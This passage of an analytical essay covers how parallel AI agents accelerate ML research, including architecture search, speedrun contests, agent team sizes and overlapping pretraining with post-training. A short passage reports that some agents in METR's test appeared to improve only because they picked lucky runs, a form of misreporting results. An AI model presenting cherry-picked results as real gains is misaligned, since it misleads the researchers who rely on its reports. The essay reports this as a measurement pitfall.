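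The searches sometimes missed the larger ideas that changed the field because their search spaces excluded them, not because too few trials ran in sequence. In 2016 Zoph and Le also searched for a better recurrent cell, a unit that reads text one word at a time. Their program chose from about 6 × 10^16 cells and improved the best known perplexity on a small language task from 66.0 to 62.4. Seven months later, researchers at Google published the Transformer, which dropped recurrence altogether. Zoph and Le's program couldn't have found it with any number of trials, because it could only combine values within a cell and couldn't propose attention between distant words.

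Human work on linear attention looks more sequential. Early versions only added new information to the memory. Later ones let old information fade at a fixed rate, then at a rate that depended on the text. DeltaNet corrected stored values instead, and Gated DeltaNet combined correction with fading. A broad search could have included that combination, but only after somebody had invented both parts.

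The best recent evidence comes from a search that was narrower than ASI-Arch and tested each design more thoroughly. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) set up 16 AI researchers, all running on GPT-6 Astra but with different scientific backgrounds. Up to eight could work at once, but they proposed designs one at a time so that each could consider the others' proposals. Of their 80 attempts, 63 produced a trained and tested model.

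Each model had 150 million weights and trained on roughly 14 billion tokens. Training one took about a hundred times as much compute as training a model in ASI-Arch's first stage, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. The whole search used about four times as much training compute as that stage, though it tested one twenty-eighth as many designs.

The team started from Gated DeltaNet-2, the latest version of the human design, and not from any of ASI-Arch's 105. Its best result, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a second memory that gives the same information to every query. Liu and colleagues then trained it at 1.3 billion weights, with the same total compute as three human designs:

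| Design | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Common-sense questions | Finding planted facts | Questions about real documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 16.27 | 53.73 | 54.99 | 33.17 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 16.05 | 53.90 | 59.11 | 32.47 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 16.05 | 52.65 | 66.86 | 32.52 |
| Context-First DeltaNet | 15.74 | 54.53 | 67.29 | 33.41 |

The new design was best on every measure, though some leads were small. Its advantage over Gated DeltaNet-2 in finding planted facts fell from 4.0 points at the smaller size to 0.4 at the larger. The comparison is fairer than ASI-Arch's because it matched compute instead of tokens, and the team rejected any design that took more than 1.2 times as long per training step as the baseline.

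The sequence of ideas seems to have mattered. When Liu and colleagues removed the researchers' private notes between attempts, the best score in the search fell from 1.04 to 0.56, even though everyone could still read the shared results. Without the different backgrounds it fell to 0.54, and the search stopped improving after attempt 22. Each figure comes from a single run, so luck may explain part of the difference.

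The winning design was attempt 68, which built on a series of earlier versions. One AI researcher added a second memory, another changed what it represented, and a third adjusted the size of its corrections. The next version updated the original memory before the second, which improved text prediction but made the other scores worse. A researcher with a background in predictive representations took this as a clue and reversed the order.

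Some steps in that sequence didn't depend on the one before. The order of updates mattered only once there was a second memory, but the team could then have tested updating either memory first, or both together, in a single round of three runs.

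## AI agents that run many experiments at once

AI agents designed Context-First DeltaNet. These agents are language models that can edit files, start programs and read the output. An agent with enough chips can start a dozen experiments at once and choose the next dozen about a minute after the results come in. The time saved depends on how often one experiment requires another's result, and on whether agents working at the same time try different things.

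### From a loop to a tree

In 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published autoresearch, a short program that sets an agent to improve the training of a small language model. The agent may change only one file, which contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop. It edits the file, trains for exactly five minutes and measures the loss on text held back from training. If the loss has fallen, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the old file and tries something else. SkyPilot, the team behind an open-source tool for running jobs on many machines, reports that Karpathy's first overnight run found about 20 improvements that together cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by 11%.

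Every edit in this loop starts from the best version so far, so each experiment has to wait for the one before it. To use more machines, an agent has to test several changes to the same version at once, or develop several versions in parallel.

The AI Scientist, a system that carries out small research projects and writes them up as papers, can run experiments one at a time or in parallel. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions. The simpler one runs up to five planned experiments in order. The other builds a tree in which each node holds a script, the plan behind it, its results and any error messages. In each round, the system picks several nodes. Some have faulty code, which it tries to repair. A language model picks the most promising of the others based on their scores, training curves and plots. The system then writes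 a changed version of each script and runs all the new versions at the same time, for up to an hour each.

Each branch here is a different change to the same code, whereas in the experiment tree described earlier, each branch stood for a possible result. The system doesn't predict any results, but when it runs two changes in the same round, it can't use the result of one to design the other.

The AI Scientist also works through four stages in order: a working prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and tests that remove one part at a time. The best node of each stage becomes the root of the next stage's tree, so a project needs at least four rounds in sequence, however many machines are available. One project takes from several hours to more than 15. An automated reviewer gave higher marks to papers from larger trees, but this doesn't show how much of the benefit came from width and how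 much from depth. Human reviewers scored one of three submitted papers above the average acceptance threshold of a conference workshop that accepted 70% of its submissions.

Choosing nodes by score can discard a good idea because its first version was poor. Juneja, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery*, give the example of an untuned Transformer that scores below an older kind of network and so never gets the tuning that would put it ahead. In their system, a reasoning model reads the code and logs of earlier nodes to judge whether a poor score came from the idea or its execution. Across 22 tasks, the system scored about 15% higher on average than leading methods.

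### Sixteen GPUs for eight hours

SkyPilot's developers gave autoresearch more machines by letting Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, use 16 GPUs for about eight hours. The agent submitted about 910 experiments, mostly in rounds of 10 to 13, and about 700 gave valid results. The loss, measured in bits per byte of text, fell from 1.003 to 0.974. The GPUs and the agent together cost less than $300.

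SkyPilot's developers used a simulation to estimate that one GPU would have taken 72 hours to reach this loss, nine times the agent's 8 hours. Nobody ran the one-GPU search, and the developers don't explain the simulation. The ninefold gain equals the increase in throughput, from about 10 experiments an hour to about 90, so the simulation may simply have assumed that one GPU would need the same 700 or so experiments. A real one-GPU agent could use every result before choosing its next experiment, so it might need fewer, but it might also get stuck and need more. The developers also had an interest in a good result, since the test showed off their own tool.

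Sixteen GPUs raised throughput only ninefold because some runs crashed and some machines were idle. The parallel search therefore used 128 GPU-hours, compared with 72 in the simulation.

It also remained a long sequence. Each round took about six minutes, including a minute for setup and for the agent to choose what came next, so eight hours held roughly 80 rounds. Most of the gain came early:

| Experiments | What the agent worked on | Loss afterwards | Share of total gain |
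|---|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | Batch size, optimizer settings and other basic choices | 0.981 | 76% |
| 200–420 | Width of the model | 0.977 | 14% |
| 420–560 | Tuning the wider model | 0.975 | 7% |
| 560–700 | Optimizer settings again | 0.974 | 3% |
| 700–910 | Combinations of the remaining settings | 0.974 | Almost none |

The choice of width is the best example of how running experiments in parallel reduced waiting. The agent tried six widths in one round, saw that wider models did better and doubled the width. It also ran small factorial designs, such as every combination of three values of one setting and four of another. But it had to find the wider model before it could tune it. If the experiments within each phase had been independent, about 220 GPUs could have cut the 80 rounds to five, one per phase, because the phases still had to run in order.

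The late gains are also less certain than the early ones. Thirteen of the GPUs were H100s and three were faster H200s, which fit more training steps into five minutes. The agent noticed that identical settings scored about 0.005 better on an H200. That difference is larger than the whole gain after experiment 420, and the score of 0.975 came from an H200, so the faster chip may explain part of that result. The agent then began screening ideas on the H100s and confirming the best two or three on the H200s. This added a round of experiments, but it was sensible because one setting that sometimes scored better than the alternatives on the H100s consistently scored worse on the H200s.

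### Longer runs on a training contest

Prime Intellect, an AI company, tested agents on a harder target, the optimizer track of the NanoGPT speedrun. Keller Jordan started this public contest, in which people train a model of 124 million weights to a fixed loss in as few steps as possible. Entrants may change the optimizer, its settings, the schedules and the starting weights, but not the model or the data.

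Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in May in which Claude Code and OpenAI's agent Codex made about 10,000 runs on idle chips, using about 14,000 H200-hours. Claude Code reduced the number of training steps needed to 2,930 and Codex to 2,950, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress. The agents were good at sweeps and at combining published methods, but neither could improve on the baseline when the rules required every idea to be new.

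More chips would not have fixed the main delays. Claude Code spent about 22 hours of its first run waiting for instructions, although it had been told to continue. Codex tested one way of normalising Muon's updates after Muon's central calculation, then took another 74 hours to get to a close variant that normalises them before it. It could have tested both in one round. The agents also kept adding parts, and only about 5% of runs tried removing any. Yet one thorough round of removal and retuning saved about 20 steps, a third of Claude Code's lead over the human entry.

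In August, Prime Intellect published a larger test, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which covers 153 runs with 18 models, each with eight H200s and no internet access. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human entry by then needed 2,600. To claim a record, an agent had to train with its recipe eight times and achieve an average loss that beat the target by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand tries.

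| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Final steps | Days | Gap to human record closed, 24 hours | Gap closed, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 41% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 36% | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 24% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 16% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 19% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3,120 | 3,105 | 2.0 | 25% | 27% |

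A day was too short to judge most of these agents. Fable 5 saved 280 steps on the first day and another 284 over the following week or so. Opus 4.8 was 60 steps behind Sonnet 5 after a day but finished 87 ahead. These comparisons are rough, because the runs differed in length and two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising one, which is successive halving with a single cut. A discarded run that started slowly might have finished better.

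When Prime Intellect compared the models after equal numbers of experiments instead of equal hours, their ranking hardly changed. The top models therefore chose better experiments and didn't just run more.

### Old failures and new pairs

Nearly all the models found the same winning ideas, and none invented a fundamentally new method. According to Prime Intellect, they differed in how they handled failures. A failed test shows only that a change didn't help the recipe as it was at the time. Weaker models dropped a whole family of ideas after one bad run, which was sometimes caused by a bug in their own code. The best models revisited old failures whenever they merged a change into the recipe, and removed parts that no longer helped.

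Re-testing earlier changes works because the effect of one change can depend on the others. Opus 5 returned to an optimizer setting under a new recipe and set a record with it. Kimi K3 removed two parts that had produced its previous record after a new form of normalisation made them useless. When Fable 5 could find no more single changes that helped, it tried pairs of changes that made results worse individually but better together. One late re-test saved 31 steps.

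Re-testing makes a search longer, because earlier results may no longer hold after each merged change. But the re-tests don't depend on one another, so they can run at the same time. An agent that has rejected 20 changes can test them all again after a merge in one round of 20 runs, or test every pair in a round of 190. Testing every combination would take more than a million runs. Re-tests and pairs are therefore a good use of machines that would otherwise be idle, as long as the agent can tell a real gain from noise.

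Some agents found that they could detect small differences between recipes with fewer runs by comparing them on the same random seed. In 42 runs, they discovered that repeating a recipe with the same seed still gives slightly different losses, because GPUs don't add numbers in exactly the same order each time. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so one run of each recipe can reveal a small difference that would otherwise take several runs of each to detect.

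### The cost of an improvement

Human contributors to the speedrun also made steady progress, and in July 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, used their work as a basis for comparison with agents. It proposed measuring an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than people only below that budget.

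METR first estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% cut in training time, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It based this on two leading contributors' recollections of how long their entries had taken and a language model's estimates for the others. METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each, over five days, to speed up a recent record on the contest's main track, which measures training time in seconds instead of steps. Each agent could use 32 H100s at once.

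The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The two oldest models seemed to improve, but their gains vanished when METR reran the final versions, because the models had picked lucky runs. This risk grows with the number of runs an agent can choose from. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's.

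Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thought the agents ran many more than they needed because the machines were always available. GPT-5.5 alone produced about 650 variants, mostly small changes to the same few settings. Running experiments in parallel meant the agents waited less than in earlier trials, when METR had given them a single machine with eight GPUs. They therefore used their thinking budget about twice as fast, and their experiments seemed slightly more ambitious. One human contributor, who mostly tested ideas on single GPUs, told METR that the bottleneck was "ideas, not compute".

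The dollar figures are rough because they depend on how much a 1% gain costs people. The horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120 if that cost is $1,000 and rises to $14,400 if it is $10,000. The figures are probably too low for newer models, since Fable 5 closed about twice as much of the gap as Opus 4.8 in Prime Intellect's test.

### Greedy and broad search with equal numbers of experiments

A broad search can finish sooner by running experiments in parallel, but it may not make better use of each experiment. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam et al., 2026) compared six strategies using the same language model and code editor, with 100 experiments per strategy on each of 18 machine-learning tasks. The AI Scientist's tree search had the highest average improvement, 0.193, on a scale where 1 is usually the full range between the worst and best possible scores. A greedy loop like Karpathy's averaged 0.192,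 and the other four strategies averaged between 0.132 and 0.178.

Despite the overall near-tie, the greedy loop did best on tasks where many small changes helped, but it got stuck where few did, and broader searches overtook it. Zou and colleagues built a seventh strategy that starts greedily and branches out once progress stalls. It scored 0.208, but they designed it after seeing the other results and tested it on the same tasks, so it still needs testing on new ones.

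All six strategies took about 27 to 32 hours per run, so these scores don't reflect the time that parallel runs could save. If the tree and the greedy loop tie, the tree is the better choice for a lab with spare chips, because it can run several of its 100 experiments at once, while the greedy loop has to wait for each result before starting the next experiment.

More experiments bring less and less in either case. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, analysed 10,469 experiments that two agents completed in 27 days on 16 H100s. One agent used Claude Opus and the other Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their task was to recognise collisions in dashcam videos. In the last 3,003 experiments, the best score after N of them roughly followed

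best score = a − b / N^0.11

where a is the ceiling and b sets the size of the starting gap. By this formula, 16 times as many experiments close only about a quarter of the remaining gap, and halving it takes about 550 times as many. The formula is only a rough description, because even the same results in random order fit such a curve fairly well. It also describes a late part of the search, after the agents had found the best kind of network.

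For the first ten days, the agents tried only networks trained on still images. Then one agent proposed a network trained on video, and by the end all of the 100 best results used it. A single round of parallel runs, one for each kind of network, could have shown its advantage on the first day if anyone had thought to include it.

### More agents with the same compute

Adding agents usually also adds compute, which makes it hard to tell what the agents themselves contribute. Several studies from 2026 hold some measure of compute fixed and vary the number of agents.

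*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested one to eight agents on 30 past data-science competitions, with one GPU per agent. The agents add their programs and scores to a shared pool, and whenever an agent is free, it changes one of the better programs or combines two. With 24 GPU-hours in total, one agent reached a percentile rank of 56.8 among human competitors in a day, and eight agents reached 59.9 in three hours. The eight agents' lead grew to 7.5 points at 144 GPU-hours, which is six days for one agent and 18 hours for eight.

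Sharing accounted for the difference. Eight agents that always started from scratch levelled off after about nine hours, at the rank that a single agent took about three days to reach. Both runs used about 72 GPU-hours, but the eight agents got there in an eighth of the time, which matters to a lab in a hurry. Hambardzumyan and colleagues regard seven of the eight GPUs as wasted, but that is true only if the lab kept them running after the agents levelled off.

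A formula fitted to all the runs suggests how to divide a budget. For N agents working for t hours,

rank = 100 × g / (g + 1), with g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1)

where the logarithms are to base 10. For a fixed number of GPU-hours C = N × t, g is largest when the two brackets are equal, which gives

N = √(0.54 × C)

The best number of agents and the best running time thus both grow with the square root of compute. A lab with four times the compute would do best with twice as many agents running for twice as long. Dividing the budget slightly wrong makes little difference. For 24 GPU-hours, the formula predicts a rank of 57 with one agent, 61 with four and 60 with eight. The tests stopped at eight agents, so predictions for larger numbers are guesswork.

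Much larger groups of agents do better when split into smaller teams. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of organizing a fixed budget of 100 agents working for 12 hours each, on 12 tasks ranging from faster GPU code to formal proofs. The agents worked alone, in teams that shared a forum, or, on four tasks, as a single team of 100. Ten teams of ten beat 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. They also beat the single large team on all four tasks, by 8% to 30%.

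The statistics of taking the best of many runs explain most of this. On a bell curve, the best of ten results is on average one standard deviation below the best of 100, so ten teams do better than 100 lone agents if working together raises the average by more than that. On one task, it raised the average from 52.1 to 79.0, or 2.3 standard deviations. A single team of 100 produces only one result. On the same task, increasing a lone agent's time from 6 to 12 hours raised the average by only 0.7 points, while two agents sharing notes for 6 hours used the same number of agent-hours and raised it by 5.4.

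Agents can also share progress by periodically restarting from the best work so far. Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, noticed that an agent tends to keep refining its early ideas. Their method starts four agents and continues with the best. At one third and two thirds of the budget, it starts four new agents with that agent's files but not its conversation, which frees them from its earlier reasoning. On 13 tasks with equal budgets, one long run scored 0.47, the best of four separate runs 0.54 and this method 0.78. The budget measured language-model use, not GPU time. If running time is proportional to language-model use and the four branches run side by side, the method takes slightly less than half as long as the single run.

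Some teams gain nothing from extra agents. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) found that a team with separate roles, such as planning and execution, only tied with one agent, even when the team had two to three times the compute. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026) compared a single agent, parallel helpers and a team of specialists under fixed time limits. The specialists' work broke down more often because several of them wrote parts of the same code. In Wang and colleagues' tests, teams also did worse when one agent assigned the work. The successful groups mostly shared results and let each agent choose what to try.

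### Duplicated ideas and shared mistakes

Copies of one model tend to propose the same ideas. Juneja and colleagues found that a model asked for its next idea usually suggests a small change to a setting such as the learning rate. They instead have the model list several ideas with a probability for each, and a separate program draws one at random, because the model tended to take the first when it picked from its own list. Long runs also overlap. In one *Fork-and-Flush* task, eight independent runs settled on only five distinct approaches.

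Using different models helps less than expected if they all see the same results. Li measured how differently the Claude and Gemini agents chose their networks, on a scale from 0 for identical choices to 0.69 for no overlap. The difference was 0.48 when the second agent joined and fell to about 0.13 as both followed the shared table of best results. However, 78% of the experiments lack a reliable record of which agent proposed them. A filter that removed near-identical proposals, together with a priority queue, left only a quarter of about 42,000 candidates to run.

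Sharing results makes agents more alike, but in *AIRA2*, agents that shared nothing stopped improving early. Small separate teams and periodic forks are compromises that let agents build on good work for a while without all following the same leader.

Sharing code also means that a bug can affect many runs. In Li's experiments, bugs changed about 8,975 of the 10,469 runs. One made the program test models on the wrong data, and another made it ignore the agents' choice of loss function. More parallel runs would only have repeated these errors. The agents repaired many crashes by themselves, but these bugs didn't cause crashes, and people had to find them.

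## Overlapping pretraining, post-training and evaluation

A lab can't post-train the final model until pretraining ends, however many agents it has. But much of the work in post-training and evaluation is finding out what to do, and the lab can start that earlier, using the intermediate checkpoints it saves throughout pretraining.

### What each stage takes from the one before

After pretraining, most large language models now go through a shorter stage called mid-training, which uses selected text with more mathematics, code or long documents. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and continues with reinforcement learning. Finally, the lab evaluates the model's abilities and safety.

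Each stage needs the previous stage's weights and information about what that model can already do, because its abilities determine which problems are worth training it on. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found in controlled experiments that reinforcement learning could carry a skill over to a new context if examples of that context made up more than 1% of the pretraining data, but not if there were almost none. A lab that saves examples of a context for mid-training therefore can't learn much by testing post-training for that context on an earlier checkpoint.

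An intermediate checkpoint gives a lab imperfect weights and information before pretraining finishes. Post-training it produces weights that the lab will mostly throw away and a recipe, meaning the examples, rewards and settings that worked. Overlapping the stages saves time if the recipe also works on the final model.

### Faster development or more frequent releases

Suppose pretraining takes 90 days and post-training takes 45, most of it spent developing the recipe. Run one after the other, they take 135 days. The lab could start pretraining its next model on day 90, as soon as the chips are free, or rehearse post-training on a checkpoint from day 60. If the rehearsal succeeds, the current model is ready on day 115, as explained below.

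| How the lab works | Days to develop a model | Days between releases |
|---|---|---|
| One model at a time | 135 | 135 |
| Next pretraining starts on day 90 | 135 | 90 |
| Rehearsal on the day-60 checkpoint | 115 | 115 |
| Both | 115 | 90 |

Working on two generations at once increases throughput, as running ten projects side by side does. Releases come closer together, but each model still takes 135 days to develop. Rehearsing post-training early shortens that time.

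More frequent releases can even slow learning from one generation to the next. In the second row, the lab starts pretraining its second model 45 days before it knows how the first turned out. The third model, which starts on day 180, is the first that can use those results throughout its training. A lab that works on one model at a time can use them from day 135.

### When early work survives later changes

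Manufacturers faced the same problem when they began designing tools and parts before the rest of a product was final, a practice called concurrent engineering. In *A Model-Based Framework to Overlap Product Development Activities*, Krishnan, Eppinger and Whitney (1997) argued against overlapping activities as much as possible, because this can raise costs and lower quality. Their model, which they applied to electronic pagers and car doors, depends on how quickly the earlier activity's output approaches its final form and how much of the later work the team must redo when that output changes.

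| | Later work is easy to adjust | Later work is hard to adjust |
|---|---|---|
| **Early output settles quickly** | Overlap freely | Settle the output early, then start |
| **Early output settles slowly** | Start from a provisional version and revise | Start only on the parts that have settled |

A lab normally fixes the architecture and the method of splitting text into tokens before pretraining begins, so engineers can write the post-training software without waiting for the trained model. They can also collect example answers and build automatic graders, which need little revision when the model improves. The best learning rate for fine-tuning depends more closely on the final weights, so it makes sense to choose it late.

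Terwiesch and Loch (1999), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Overlapping Development Activities*, tested a similar idea on 140 completed projects in several electronics industries. Overlap shortened development more when teams could resolve uncertainty early. This result fits the model, but the companies chose how to organise their own projects, so better managers may explain part of it.

An automotive executive quoted by Terwiesch, Loch and De Meyer compared designing a car to building a house. A kitchen planner can't wait for the walls to go up, but one who starts from preliminary floor plans is "likely to do it twice". The executive complained that planners expected the usual floor plans six months sooner and didn't understand that early plans were provisional. A lab makes the same mistake if it treats a checkpoint from day 60 as the final model delivered a month early.

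### How likely the recipe has to work

In the 135-day project, the lab starts developing its recipe on the day-60 checkpoint and finishes 45 days later, on day 105. The final pretrained model has been ready since day 90. Applying the recipe to it takes ten days, so the finished model is ready on day 115, 20 days sooner than in series.

If the recipe fails on the final model, the lab redoes all 45 days of post-training and finishes on day 160, which is 25 days later than in series. With p as the chance that the recipe transfers, the expected finish is

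115p + 160(1 − p) = 160 − 45p

This equals 135 when p = 25/45, or about 56%. If p is lower, the lab would do better on average to wait for the final model.

The starting day changes the answer considerably:

| Rehearsal starts | Finish if the recipe transfers | Finish if it fails | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 45 | Day 100 | Day 145 | 22% |
| Day 60 | Day 115 | Day 160 | 56% |
| Day 75 | Day 130 | Day 175 | 89% |

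An early rehearsal of post-training can be worthwhile at lower odds of success, because the recipe is ready when pretraining ends. But a day-45 checkpoint is also less like the final model, so its recipe is less likely to work on that model. A late rehearsal is hardly worthwhile, since the lab would save at most five days and risk losing 40.

The lab can reduce the risk by checking sooner whether the recipe transfers. From day 90 it has both the final model and most of a recipe, so it can run a ten-day trial alongside the remaining work. If the trial shows that the recipe won't transfer, the lab can start again on day 100 and finish on day 145. The break-even chance then falls from 56% to 33%.

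With more people and chips, it could also start ordinary post-training on the final model on day 90, however the rehearsal goes. It would then finish by day 135 at the latest, and on day 121 on average if the recipe has a 70% chance of transferring. If the recipe does transfer, 25 days of the backup team's work are wasted.

Total failure is the worst case. If the lab has to redo less than 20 days of work, it still finishes sooner than it would running the stages in series.

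### Post-training an unfinished model

The best evidence that trial runs of post-training can start early comes from small models. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with one billion weights on 50 billion tokens and applied several post-training methods to intermediate checkpoints. Reinforcement learning on the four-billion-token checkpoint raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems from about 2% to about 18%. From ten billion tokens on, reinforcement learning alone did about as well as the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning.

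A lab that wants to choose a recipe early needs the ranking of methods more than their scores. Bansal and colleagues tried averaging the updates from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning at every step. At every checkpoint they tested, this gave the highest chance of at least one correct answer in 32 attempts, among methods that used one example solution per problem. A lab using this measure would therefore have picked the same method at an early checkpoint as at the end.

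The earliest checkpoints were less reliable. Between four and ten billion tokens, some reinforcement learning runs failed to improve the model at all, depending on the random seed, so a lab that tried a method only once could have rejected it because of an unlucky run. Bansal and colleagues left the failed runs out of their main results. About 20% of the pretraining data was mathematics, much more than usual, which probably helped reinforcement learning work so early.

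On harder competition problems, reinforcement learning from these checkpoints worked less well. Pretraining a model four times as large on the same data didn't increase the gain from reinforcement learning, but adding ten billion tokens of mostly mathematical text did. A rehearsal before pretraining ends on day 90 could therefore reveal a gap in the pretraining data while there is still time to fill it. However, Bansal and colleagues mixed in the extra text from the start, so they didn't test whether adding it late works as well.

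Starting early can also make post-training look harder than it is. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model with 1.4 billion weights on problems that required looking progressively further ahead. Fine-tuning started from checkpoints taken at about 2, 21 and 210 billion tokens of pretraining. The latest checkpoint reached a lookahead of 24 steps with about a ninth of the compute that the earliest needed. Within the same compute budget, the latest reached 57 steps and both earlier checkpoints reached 27. A lab that practiced on either earlier checkpoint would have underestimated what the same training could achieve on the latest one.

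Some failures come from the test rather than the model. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), several early checkpoints seemed unable to learn multiplication from reinforcement learning. They had learned to give correct answers but not to stop writing afterwards, so the evaluation program marked those answers wrong. The lab has to read some of the model's answers before concluding that a recipe doesn't work.

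### Reusing the rehearsal

The fine-tuned weights from a rehearsal may be useful as well as the recipe. Let m be the weights of a checkpoint and m′ its weights after fine-tuning. The difference,

Δ = m′ − m

records every change that fine-tuning made. A lab can add Δ to the final pretrained model in minutes, without training, and hope that the same changes help there.

In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tested this on OLMo 2, an open model with seven billion weights whose developers published its intermediate checkpoints. They fine-tuned five checkpoints on the same 220,000 mathematics examples. They then took the weight changes from each of the first four, added them separately to the final pretrained model, and fine-tuned each combination again. The table gives the percentage of grade-school problems that the final model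 solved.

| Source of the changes | Changes added, no training | Then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5 | 75.5 |
| 32% through main pretraining | 19.6 | 78.6 |
| 65% through main pretraining | 17.3 | 78.7 |
| End of main pretraining | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| Halfway through mid-training | 77.1 | 77.2 |

Changes from the 65% checkpoint (about day 60 in the worked example) ruined the final model when added directly. Changes from halfway through mid-training worked slightly better than fine-tuning the final model in the ordinary way. Lin and colleagues concluded that the method works best when the two checkpoints have similar weights.

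Even the changes that damaged a model were a good starting point for further training. The model that had dropped to 17.3% reached 78.7% after fine-tuning, about three points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning, and models that started this way usually learned faster. Part of that gain may come from training on the same examples twice. Still, a rehearsal can shorten the final model's training even when its weights don't transfer directly.

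The same experiment shows how much a rehearsal can mislead a lab about the gain from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised the 65% checkpoint's score by 31 points, from 19.4% to 50.7%, but raised the final model's by only 10, because mid-training had already taught the final model much of what the examples contained. A lab that had planned its post-training around the earlier result would have spent a lot of effort on a skill the model would soon learn anyway.

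Fine-tuning changes can also carry over from one released version of a model to the next. When Lin and colleagues added the fine-tuning changes from Llama 3.0 to the pretrained Llama 3.1, the resulting model followed instructions slightly better than Meta's post-trained Llama 3.1. But it scored only 29.9% on competition mathematics, compared with 50.3% for Meta's version, because it lacked the post-training improvements Meta made between the two releases.

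Such transfer requires models that share a training history. *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (2025) describes how to train small add-on modules that keep working when developers train the base model further. The method works less well when they pretrain a new model from different random weights, as Meta did between Llama 2 and Llama 3, because weights in the same position no longer have the same role in both networks. Checkpoints of one run can exchange weight changes because they share a history, and population-based training can copy weights between models for the same reason. Developers usually have to run the training recipe again for a new generation of models.

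### Learning-rate decay at the end of pretraining

The final part of pretraining may change a model more than earlier parts of the same length, because many labs lower the learning rate then. In the *ArchSpace* runs, this decay moved one run from eighth place to first. It can also change how the model responds to post-training.

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) studied forgetting, the loss of general abilities during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned successive checkpoints of SmolLM3 with the same settings. Forgetting stayed roughly level while the pretraining learning rate was constant and jumped when the rate began to fall. The model's sharpness rose at the same time. They estimated sharpness by adding random noise to the model's weights and measuring how much its predictions changed. They did not claim that the learning rate decay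 caused the change, but the timing is strong evidence that it did.

A fine-tuning learning rate chosen on day 60 may therefore be too high for the final model, even though it caused no problems in the rehearsal. Rofin and colleagues recommend the lowest rate at which the model still learns the new task, which would also make a recipe safer to transfer.

The amount of pretraining seems to matter too. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an earlier open model. The checkpoint at three trillion tokens was better than the one at 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning, but more than 2% worse on several standard tests afterwards. In separate experiments with much smaller models, the learning rate was lowered to zero in every run, and models with more pretraining still lost more when fine-tuned, so decay is unlikely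 to be the whole explanation.

These results come from small models, and Springer and colleagues didn't see the decline in OLMo models with seven billion weights trained on up to three trillion tokens. But the results are a warning that a recipe can score higher on a snapshot than on the final model, the reverse of what most labs would expect.

One response is to pretrain without learning rate decay. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with one and eight billion weights under several schedules and tuned the fine-tuning learning rate separately for each. Without decay, the larger model scored 0.8 points below the best alternative before fine-tuning and 1.1 points above it afterwards. For the smaller model, the figures were 1.7 below and 0.3 above. These gains are modest, and the tests covered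 only supervised fine-tuning. Omitting the decay also suits a lab that overlaps stages, because the day-60 checkpoint has then gone through the same kind of training as the final model.

### Branching from a run at any point

Older learning-rate schedules almost always produce poor mid-run checkpoints. Cosine decay, for example, lowers the learning rate until the planned end of training, so a checkpoint from the middle has had only half the decay. *EvoLM* (2025) compared checkpoints from a 160-billion-token run with models trained on complete runs of 20 or 40 billion tokens. At the same number of tokens, the checkpoints did worse on both general tests and mathematics.

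A warmup-stable-decay schedule, like the one in the *ArchSpace* runs, avoids this by keeping the learning rate constant for most of the run. At any point in this constant phase, the lab can copy the checkpoint to other chips and train the copy briefly while lowering its learning rate, and the main run continues unchanged. The copy then resembles a model that has finished a shorter pretraining run, so the lab can rehearse post-training and evaluation on it.

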